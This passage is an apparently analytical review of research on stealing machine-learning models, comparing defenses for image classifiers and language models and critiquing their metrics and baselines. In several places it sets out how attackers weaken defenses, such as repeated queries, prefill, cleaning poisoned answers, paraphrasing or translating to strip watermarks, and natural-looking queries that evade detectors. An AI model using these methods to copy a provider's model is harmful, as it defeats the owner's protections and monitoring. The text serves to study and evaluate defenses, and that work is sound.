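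‖*G*ᵀ*ŷ*/‖*G*ᵀ*ŷ*‖ − *G*ᵀ*y*/‖*G*ᵀ*y*‖‖², subject to ‖*ŷ* − *y*‖₁ ≤ ε.

This maximizes the angle between the two directions. The budget ε can be at most 2, the distance between two answers that put all their probability on different classes. Because the defender can't see the copy, it computes *G* from a stand-in network with random weights.

The defense finds the single class that would turn the direction furthest and blends it into the clean answer until the change reaches the budget ε. If that class is "boxer" and ε is 0.5, (0.9, 0.1, 0) becomes (0.675, 0.075, 0.25). An optional constraint keeps the top answer unchanged.

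Orekondy and colleagues plot the defended service's accuracy against the copy's accuracy, with one point for each value of ε. In the ideal corner, the service is as accurate as before and the copy is no better than chance. On MNIST, the defense reduced the accuracy of a Knockoff Nets copy from 99.1% to 69.8% while lowering the service's accuracy by less than one point. On CUB200, it reduced the copy's accuracy from 65.1% to 41.9% while lowering the service's accuracy by two points.

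According to their abstract, the defense multiplies the attacker's error rate by up to 85. A small denominator can inflate this ratio too. In the two examples above, the copy's error rose about 34-fold on MNIST and 1.7-fold on CUB200, although its accuracy fell by 29 and 23 points respectively. The "chance" corner may also be too low a floor, since the attacker in most of these tests starts from a pre-trained network.

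The service's accuracy falls slowly at first because the probabilities in a confident prediction can change a lot before the top class does. At most half the budget can come off the top class, so a victim model that gives "beagle" a probability of 1 still ranks it first at any ε below 1. Orekondy and colleagues give 0.95 to 0.99 as reasonable budgets on CIFAR-10. Budgets that large would badly distort the probabilities for a customer who relies on them.

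The choice between the two versions also depends on the attacker. An attacker who trained only on labels could recover up to all of the copy's original performance when the defense preserved the top answer. The same attacker still lost nine points on CIFAR-10 when the defense could change the top answer. That protection requires returning some wrong labels. The attacker probably receives them more often than customers do, because the victim is less certain about the attacker's unrelated images.

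### Gradient redirection

Mazeika and colleagues replace the angle with a target direction *z* chosen by the defender. Their method, gradient redirection, maximizes

⟨*G*ᵀ*ŷ*, *z*⟩, subject to ‖*ŷ* − *y*‖₁ ≤ ε,

where the brackets denote the inner product, which is large when training moves the copy far in direction *z*. Each class then has a value, the distance that training toward it would move the copy along *z*. The best answer adds ε/2 to the most valuable class and takes the same amount from the least valuable ones. If "boxer" is the most valuable class and "basset hound" the least, a budget of 0.5 turns (0.9, 0.1, 0) into (0.75, 0, 0.25). Mazeika and colleagues prove that this procedure is optimal for a given *G* and *z*.

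The full defense, GRAD², sets every entry of *z* to 1. This direction is arbitrary, but it is the same for every image, so the alterations add up instead of canceling out. GRAD² also trains its stand-in network on the attacker's own queries, which the experiments assume the defender has before answering any of them. A live service would have to identify the attacker's queries and update the stand-in as they arrive. Part of the advantage over Prediction Poisoning may therefore come from having the attacker's queries in advance.

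The table shows the accuracy of copies of a CIFAR-100 classifier made with CIFAR-10 images. The victim was 75.0% accurate and the undefended copy 55.5%. The defenses reduce the service's accuracy by the same amount in the first two columns of figures and have the same average ℓ1 distance in the last two. "Random" blends in a randomly chosen wrong class.

| Defense | Service loses 1 point | Service loses 5 points | Distance 0.2 | Distance 0.5 |
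|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.1% | 45.5% | 52.2% | 49.4% |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 52.4% | 39.8% | 49.4% | 38.8% |
| Prediction Poisoning | 47.8% | 41.4% | 53.3% | 48.0% |
| GRAD² | 44.8% | 36.3% | 52.0% | 43.2% |

The ranking of defenses depends on how utility is measured and how much of it the service can lose. When the service can lose only one point of accuracy, GRAD² protects best and Adaptive Misinformation worst, behind even random changes. When the limit is instead a distance of 0.5, Adaptive Misinformation is best by more than four points. Prediction Poisoning beats Adaptive Misinformation at an accuracy loss of one point but not at five, so a paper that tested one setting of each could have reported either defense as better.

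Defenses with the same average distance can spread their changes differently. An average of 0.5 can mean that every answer changes by 0.5, or that a quarter change by the maximum of 2 and the rest not at all. Adaptive Misinformation works more like the second case, which may explain why it does well in the last column. It may do badly in the first column because this victim model often has low confidence on ordinary images, so customers get misleading answers too.

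Mazeika and colleagues also average the distance over the attacker's queries, but they measure the loss of accuracy on ordinary test images. A defense that singles out unusual inputs could produce a much smaller distance for honest customers. A fair comparison would measure both the distance and the loss of accuracy on customers' inputs.

They conclude that GRAD² outperformed all prior defenses, but their tables show only that it was usually the best at a fixed loss of accuracy, with more mixed results at a fixed distance. The comparison also depends on the attacker's data. When the CUB200 service could lose one point of accuracy, Adaptive Misinformation held the copy to 35.3% accuracy against an attacker with general photographs, compared with 42.1% for GRAD². Against an attacker with photographs from matching bird classes, the two defenses were almost equal at about 46%.

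These figures don't show how much of the attacker's gain remains, because neither paper reports a realistic baseline for an attacker who makes no queries. In the first column, GRAD² lowers the CIFAR-100 copy's accuracy by 10.7 points. That removes 69% of the gain if the attacker could have reached 40% accuracy without queries, but 24% if the attacker could have reached only 10%.

### One criterion for the attacker's error and the owner's loss

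Model Privacy, the framework of Wang and colleagues, makes the comparison at equal utility part of the definition of a good defense. It calls the copy's guaranteed error the privacy level. For a defense *M* and *n* queries,

Privacy level = min over attacks, max over victims *f*, of E[ℓ(*f*, *f̂*)],

where *f̂* is the copy and ℓ measures its distance from the clean victim. The attacks and victims come from sets specified in advance. The owner's utility loss is the average distance between clean and released answers to an honest user's queries. The best defense has the highest privacy level among those whose utility loss is at most *U*ₙ, a limit the owner chooses. Wang and colleagues compare this to statistical testing, where researchers fix the rate of false positives before looking for the test that detects the most.

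The framework shows why two defenses that add the same error to customers' answers can differ greatly in how well they protect the model. Suppose a model estimates a dog's weight, and ℓ is the squared error. Adding 2 kg to every answer gives customers an error of 4, and a copy that learns the shifted answers has the same error. Random noise with a standard deviation of 2 kg also gives customers an error of 4, but an attacker who averages 100 answers about similar dogs reduces the error to 0.04. Wang and colleagues prove a related result for linear classifiers that return labels. If the service flips fewer than half the labels at random, the copy's error still falls in proportion to 1/*n*, as it does without a defense.

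Some of their defenses do better than a constant shift. One of these, Order Disguise, defends against attackers who fit a polynomial. It alters the answers so that the attacker chooses a polynomial whose degree is too high, which can make the copy's error larger than the customers' loss. The defender has to know the attacker's learning method for this to work.

Most of the proofs assume that honest users and the attacker send independent queries from the same distribution, all in one batch. This rules out the difference between their queries that Adaptive Misinformation relies on. The main results also concern models that output a single number, and they use squared error to measure how well everyone does. An owner might care more about a few large errors than many small ones, or about accuracy instead of closeness to the victim model.

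The criterion measures the copy's error from zero and doesn't account for what the attacker could have built alone. It is also hard to measure, because the definition requires the best attack and the worst-case victim, but the experiments test one attack on one victim at a time. The measured error could be above or below the true privacy level.

### Repeated runs and a fair attacker

Small differences between defenses may be due to chance. In one of Mazeika and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the copy of the undefended model was 91.0% accurate, while the copy made under Prediction Poisoning at a distance of 0.1 was 91.3% accurate. The defense probably didn't help the attacker, but the tables don't show how much results varied between runs. Wang and colleagues repeated their polynomial experiment 100 times and their toxic-comment experiment ten times. The Black-Box Dissector paper reports averages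 and standard deviations over five runs of its attack. When comparing defenses, researchers should repeat the undefended run as often as the defended ones, because an error in it affects every comparison.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 table may contain an error of this kind. For an attack with artificially altered images, it gives the undefended copy an accuracy of 63.51% under direct training and 74.41% under three attacks that try to recover clean outputs. With no defense there is nothing to recover, so all four figures should match, as they do with natural images (87.42%). The 63.51% is also exactly the figure for training only on labels, which suggests a copying error. ModelGuard-W appears to reduce the accuracy of direct training by 26 points if the reference is 63.51% and by 36 points if it is 74.41%. With the lower reference, rounding probabilities to one decimal even appears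 to raise the copy's accuracy by 10 points.

The attacker's training settings can also bias the comparison. Suppose a researcher picks the learning rate that works best on undefended outputs, and the copy scores 90% without the defense and 74% with it. At a lower learning rate, the scores are 88% and 81%. With the first learning rate, the defense appears to lower the score by 16 points, but an attacker who retunes loses only nine, from 90% to 81%. To retune properly, the attacker needs some correctly labelled examples, because the settings that best fit the defended outputs may reproduce their errors.

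A longer training run might recover some of the accuracy that a copy loses to Prediction Poisoning. At a budget of about 1 on CIFAR-10, the defense turned each training step by only 24.9° on average, even when the defender knew the copy's parameters, and Orekondy and colleagues say that a deviation of this size slows learning. They tried three other architectures, two other optimizers and repeated queries, but none helped the attacker as much as training only on labels. Mazeika and colleagues trained every copy for 50 epochs (passes through the data) with the same schedule. They tested another architecture and training on labels alone, but they don't report retuning the learning rate or training length for each defense.

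## The same questions for language models

Suppose the dog company replaces its classifier with a language model that answers questions in sentences. A customer asks whether a beagle would suit a small flat. The victim might write three paragraphs about exercise and barking, while a copy gives the same advice in one sentence. A researcher can't check whether the two models agree by matching their outputs, as they could with the classifier's labels, because two good answers may share almost no wording.

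Attackers also start from a better position with language models, because they rarely train the copy from scratch. They usually take an open model that can already write, reason and code, and continue its training on the victim's answers, a process called distillation. The open model already had many of the copy's abilities before distillation.

For language models, success has three measures. Capability is the share of test problems that the copy solves, which corresponds to a classifier's accuracy. Text similarity between the copy's outputs and the victim's replaces the agreement measure used for classifiers. Traceability is the owner's ability to show later that a model learned from the victim.

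BERTScore is a common measure of text similarity. It uses a language model to turn each word of both texts into a list of numbers that represents the word's meaning in context. It then matches each word in the copy's answer with the most similar word in the victim's and averages the similarities to get a precision *P*. Matching in the other direction gives a recall *R*, and the two combine as *F* = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Unrelated English texts already get a high *F*, so researchers usually rescale it to (*F* − *b*)/(1 − *b*), where *b* is the average for unrelated pairs. Identical texts then score 1, and texts no more alike than unrelated ones score about 0. Texts that give opposite advice can still score high if they use nearly the same words, as in "Beagles need a lot of exercise" and "Beagles need very little exercise."

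### Six attacks on the same model

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares six attacks and ten defenses under matched conditions. In the main comparison of attacks, the victim is Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open 70-billion-parameter model that stands in for a commercial one. Each attacker sends 1,000 queries and trains Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is about a ninth of the size. The paper measures capability as average accuracy on six public tests of science, general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and math, and it measures text similarity on 3,000 other prompts.

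The simplest attack, SeqKD, trains the copy on the victim's unmodified answers. Model Leeching puts queries into templates and keeps only the answer text it extracts from each response. QEDKS expands three seed questions into hundreds of templated and follow-up questions. LoRD, SODA and GAD use both the victim's answers and the copy's own attempts in training.

| Attack | Average accuracy | Text similarity | Repeated four-word sequences |
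|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 61.12% | 0.338 | 12% |
| SeqKD | 61.10% | 0.337 | 12% |
| Model Leeching | 61.05% | 0.073 | 6% |
| QEDKS | 59.10% | 0.349 | 12% |
| LoRD | 57.41% | 0.289 | 19% |
| GAD | 55.80% | 0.148 | 56% |

SeqKD and Model Leeching are almost equal in accuracy, but the text from SeqKD's copy is much more similar to the victim's. QEDKS ranks fourth in accuracy and first in similarity. Model Leeching probably scores low on similarity because its copy was trained only on extracted answers, not on the victim's full responses.

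The average also hides large differences between tests. GAD's copy is the best of the six at grade-school math (86.05%) but the worst on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many school and university subjects (35.10%). Model Leeching's copy is the best on MMLU (63.35%) but the worst at grade-school math (77.48%).

On five of the six tests, the researchers checked which of the listed options the copy assigned the highest probability and did not evaluate any text it wrote. A copy can do reasonably well on such tests even if its writing is poor. GAD's writing probably is poor, since more than half of its four-word sequences are repeated. Accuracy measured this way is therefore weak evidence that a copy could replace the victim as a product.

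### What the stolen answers add

Liu and colleagues also varied the query budget for four of the attacks. Each cell below gives accuracy and then text similarity.

| Attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.70%, 0.343 | 61.10%, 0.337 | 60.54%, 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.86%, 0.344 | 61.12%, 0.338 | 61.44%, 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68%, 0.337 | 61.05%, 0.073 | 56.30%, −0.009 |
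| QEDKS | 59.88%, 0.350 | 59.10%, 0.349 | 57.69%, 0.350 |

Using a hundred times as many queries improved accuracy only for SODA, by 0.6 points, and did not improve similarity for any attack. At 10,000 queries, the output of SeqKD's and SODA's copies had become very repetitive, which may explain why their similarity fell. Liu and colleagues conclude that the effect of a larger query budget depends on how an attack collects queries and trains the copy.

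A simpler explanation is that the copies had little to learn from these queries. Liu and colleagues don't report the no-query baseline, which is the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before the theft. The SeqKD copy with 100 queries is probably close to it, because SeqKD combines 32 answers into each update, so 100 answers allow only three or four small updates. If the original model scores about 60.7%, SeqKD gained less than half a point from 1,000 stolen answers, and QEDKS, LoRD and GAD made the model worse. The accuracy ranking would then mostly show which attacks did the least damage to an already good model.

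Distillation can add much more when it targets a skill the starting model lacks. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for models before distillation. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model without instruction training, improved from 34.5% to 61.1% on three math tests after learning from a larger model's solutions. By contrast, 80% of the queries available in Liu and colleagues' benchmark were ordinary chat prompts, and the model they trained could already follow instructions.

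### Answers that are harder to learn from

An anti-distillation defense changes the victim's text so that a copy learns less from it. Liu and colleagues tested three such defenses. The first, antidistillation sampling (ADS), was also used in the experiments in *The Distillation Game*. The second, DOGe, fine-tunes the victim to make its answers less useful for training, and the third, Trace Rewriting, has a language model rewrite each answer before release. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the victim was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and the attackers trained Qwen2.5-7B with 1,000 queries.

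| Attack | No defense | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.62% | 56.79% | 56.55% | 57.28% |
| SODA | 57.68% | 58.26% | 57.48% | 57.09% |
| QEDKS | 63.34% | 59.83% | 63.77% | 62.56% |

ADS lowered the accuracy of QEDKS's copy by 3.5 points and its text similarity from 0.142 to −0.074. It changed the accuracy of SeqKD's and SODA's copies by less than a point, and SODA's copy got slightly better. ADS would therefore look useful if tested only against QEDKS but nearly worthless if tested only against SeqKD.

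Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how each attack uses the answers. SeqKD and SODA may instead have learned too little for a defense to make much difference. QEDKS trained with a learning rate ten times SeqKD's and made about 125 updates, compared with SeqKD's 31. Keeping each attack's own training settings is faithful to the attacks, but it means the comparison doesn't isolate how they collect and use answers. The small effect on SeqKD is therefore weak evidence that ADS would fail against an attacker who copied the victim's answers directly but trained with a higher learning rate and more updates.

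Chance could also explain most of the differences in the table. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues trained another SeqKD copy of the undefended Llama victim with 1,000 queries. It scored 58.29%, compared with 61.10% in the main comparison, although they describe the same models and training settings for both. This unexplained 2.8-point gap is larger than every effect in the table except ADS's effect on QEDKS. They don't report variation over repeated runs.

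The benchmark also doesn't measure what honest customers lose. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) measures both this loss and the effect on the attacker for nine settings of simpler defenses. Three settings paraphrase the answers with increasing freedom, three replace 5%, 15% or 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones, two cut answers off at 512 or 1,024 tokens, and one removes the reasoning, leaving only the result. The attacker sends each of 10,000 prompts to Qwen3-14B once and trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the answers it receives.

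The table shows the strongest setting of each kind. MATH-500 contains competition math problems, HumanEval+ contains programming problems, and MT-Bench uses another language model to grade conversations from 1 to 10. The three middle figures in the last column are calculated from the relative losses Jiang reports.

| Defense | Copy, MATH-500 | Copy, HumanEval+ | Copy, MT-Bench | Victim, MATH-500 |
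|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78.4% |
| Free paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 72.2% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 60.0% |
| 512-token limit | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 68.2% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 12.6% |

Only removing the reasoning hurt a copy much, and only in math. In the other 26 combinations of defense and test, the copy kept at least 93% of the undefended copy's score. Jiang suggests that coding ability survives because a program already contains the steps of its solution. The apparent improvement in programming from 91.5% to 93.9% is a difference of four problems out of 164, so it probably means nothing.

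Customers often lost more than the attacker. When 30% of the answers were wrong, the victim model's math score fell by about 18 points, while the copy's fell by 1.2.

The victim's score of 12.6% without reasoning is hard to explain, because the defense deletes steps from answers the victim has already finished, which shouldn't change the final result. The low score suggests that the deletion often removed the result too, or left it in a form the scoring program couldn't read. If it removed the result, the copy trained largely on answers without a usable result, and its drop to 31.4% would overstate what an attacker loses when a service withholds only the reasoning.

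Jiang's main measure of protection is the defended copy's score divided by the undefended copy's, which is 31.4/67.8 = 0.46 for this defense. The ratio leaves out the no-query baseline. Jiang says the defended copy is worse than the model the attacker started with but gives no score for that model, so readers can't tell whether even undefended distillation improved its math. The experiments also use only one pair of models, both from the same developer. The attacker doesn't filter the answers, or reweight them as Allouah and colleagues' adaptive attacker did.

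### Query budget, data budget and interface

A deterministic classifier gives the same answer to a photograph every time, so an attacker learns nothing by sending it twice. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so an attacker can send it repeatedly and keep the best answer. Libon and colleagues therefore separate the query budget *Q*, the total number of calls, from the data budget *D*, the number of different prompts the attacker has. Most earlier tests set *Q* equal to *D*, with no discussion of the choice.

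They complete the threat model with an interface profile *P*, which covers what users can send, what the provider does to the output, and what the service returns. For example, users may be able to set the randomness of the answers or write the opening words of a response. The provider may summarize the model's reasoning or filter its text. The service may return only text, or it may also return token probabilities.

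Libon and colleagues tested ADS at five strengths on 5,231 grade-school math problems. The victim remained at least 70% accurate at every strength. Their attacker always deleted repetitive passages from the answers. When *Q* equaled *D*, the attacker could ask again about problems the victim had got wrong only by skipping others, and doing so hardly helped. At the three weakest strengths, the copy regained almost all the accuracy it had lost to ADS when the attacker had at least twice as many queries as problems.

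Changing the interface weakened the defense further. Some services let a user supply the first words of the model's answer, a feature called prefill. When the attacker supplied a single ordinary word, the copy's accuracy rose by about five more points, and with larger budgets accuracy recovered almost completely at all five strengths. According to Libon and colleagues, DeepSeek offers prefill, while Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. So if a provider tested ADS without prefill and added it later, the test would no longer apply.

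Their experiments also show why the starting model's score matters. At the higher strengths, a copy trained on the raw ADS answers was less accurate than the model the attacker started with, so the defense seemed to have removed all the gain from stealing. When the attacker deleted the repetitions from the answers before training, the copy was more accurate than the starting model at every strength.

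The results for larger query budgets depend on the attacker knowing which answers are wrong. Answers are easy to check for published math problems that come with solutions, and for programs the attacker can test. They are harder to check for essays or unsolved research questions, where extra queries might help much less. Libon and colleagues also kept the data budget fixed, so their experiments don't show how much its size matters.

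Liu and colleagues describe a related position paper, *Benchmarking Unauthorized Distillation Should Be Attack-Defense Co-evaluation Under API Constraints* (Kurmanji and co-workers, June 2026). It proposes separate tests for attackers who choose their own queries, distillation from a fixed set of answers, detection, and intervention by the provider, but includes no experiments. Testing the first two separately would help in comparing methods such as QEDKS and SeqKD, which differ in both their queries and their training.

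Researchers also have to choose when to score the copy. An attacker who wants a strong reasoning model would probably continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training favors the attempts that reach the right result. Javaheri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on answers protected by ADS. Straight after distillation, the copy averaged 38.0% on three math tests without the defense, 34.9% with low poisoning (their term for the strength of ADS) and 30.7% with mild poisoning. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 40.6%, 40.8% and 41.3%, so the defense no longer had any visible effect. However, reinforcement learning without any stolen answers reached 40.3%, so undefended theft had added only 0.3 points on average, and there was almost no gain for a defense to remove. Minerva Math, one of the harder tests, provides better evidence because theft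 added 2.5 points there, and the poisoned copies kept nearly all of that gain. A second model, Llama-3.2-3B, gave the opposite result. Undefended theft raised its final score from 24.3% to 27.9%, but the copies with low and mild poisoning ended at 22.3% and 21.4%, below the model that used no stolen answers. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the victim had become a worse teacher, since low poisoning already reduced its accuracy by 10%, but the attacker still gained nothing. They cite Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 as an example of a laboratory measuring the copy straight after distillation in its own evaluation.

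### Spotting the attack from its queries

Liu and colleagues tested three detectors on batches of 50 queries, using 20 batches from each attack. PRADA and SEAT come from research on image classifiers. The third, MMD, compares the distribution of a batch with that of ordinary traffic.

MMD and SEAT flagged every QEDKS batch, but MMD flagged no SeqKD batches and SEAT flagged only one. QEDKS generates hundreds of questions from a few templates and seeds, while SeqKD mostly sends prompts written by real users. PRADA missed every QEDKS batch and caught one SeqKD batch. As with images, these detectors rarely catch an attacker whose queries look natural.

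The false alarm rates are nearly uninformative because the researchers measured them on only four ordinary batches. PRADA's 25% rate means it wrongly flagged one batch. MMD and SEAT flagged none, but a detector that wrongly flags 30% of ordinary batches would also flag none of four 24% of the time. The researchers set the thresholds for MMD and PRADA to flag roughly the most unusual 5% of ordinary batches. In the earlier example of one thief among 10,000 accounts, that would mean about 500 false accusations if each account sent one batch.

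### Tracing a copy to its source

Three of the ten defenses (ADFP, GINSEW and Radioactivity) are watermarks that put a hidden statistical pattern into the victim's answers. Liu and colleagues checked whether a detector responds to the pattern by running the detector on pairs of copies, one trained on marked answers and one on unmarked answers.

This control casts doubt on the strongest result. Radioactivity reports a *p*-value, the probability of finding a pattern at least as strong by chance if the model had never seen the mark. The QEDKS copy trained on marked answers had a *p*-value of 2.54 × 10⁻⁸, which would look like overwhelming proof in a dispute, but the copy trained on unmarked answers had nearly the same value, 2.61 × 10⁻⁸. The detector must have responded to something other than the mark in the copy's text, and a model unrelated to the victim might set it off too. With SODA, the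 evidence was even stronger against the unmarked copy (*p* = 0.0275) than against the marked one (*p* = 0.177).

The other two defenses, ADFP and GINSEW, left no convincing trace. ADFP's score was zero for SeqKD and SODA and corresponded to a *p*-value of about 0.88 for QEDKS. GINSEW's signal-to-noise scores were all below 10⁻¹⁹, so the differences between them are probably rounding error, although Liu and colleagues say that GINSEW separated marked from unmarked copies most clearly under QEDKS.

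A fourth method, DuFFin, needs no mark. The owner asks the suspect model multiple-choice questions and measures how often it agrees with the victim. On 508 questions, the three copies agreed with the victim 25%, 25% and 47% of the time, while four models that hadn't learned from the victim's answers agreed between 28% and 71% of the time. A copy scored higher than one of these four controls in only two of the 12 pairings. The control with 71% was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which comes from the same developer and product line as the victim and may share training data with it. Without that control, a copy still scored higher in only two of the nine remaining pairings.

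The DuFFin results include one of the untrained starting models, Qwen2.5-7B, which agreed with the victim on 27.8% of the questions. Agreement was 25.2% after SeqKD, a difference that could be due to chance, and 46.7% after QEDKS. This supports the suspicion that the Qwen copy learned very little from SeqKD, and that the test of ADS against SeqKD therefore had little to measure.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could remove a mark by rewriting the answers before training on them, either by paraphrasing them or by translating them into French and back. They sensibly count the removal as a success only if the mark first shows up in the copy and then fades after rewriting. Radioactivity comes closest to meeting this standard. The *p*-value for a SeqKD copy was 0.901 with unmarked answers, 0.309 with marked ones, 0.528 after paraphrasing and 0.797 after translation. Liu and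 colleagues read this as a weakening of the mark, but a *p*-value of 0.309 was already too high to be convincing, so the attacker had no real evidence to remove.

The rewriting damaged the copies. For copies made from Radioactivity's marked answers, paraphrasing lowered accuracy from 58.05% to 56.05% and text similarity from 0.377 to 0.173, while translation lowered them to 48.62% and 0.088. A researcher who measured only the mark would count translation as the better attack, although its copy was almost certainly worse than the model the attacker started with.
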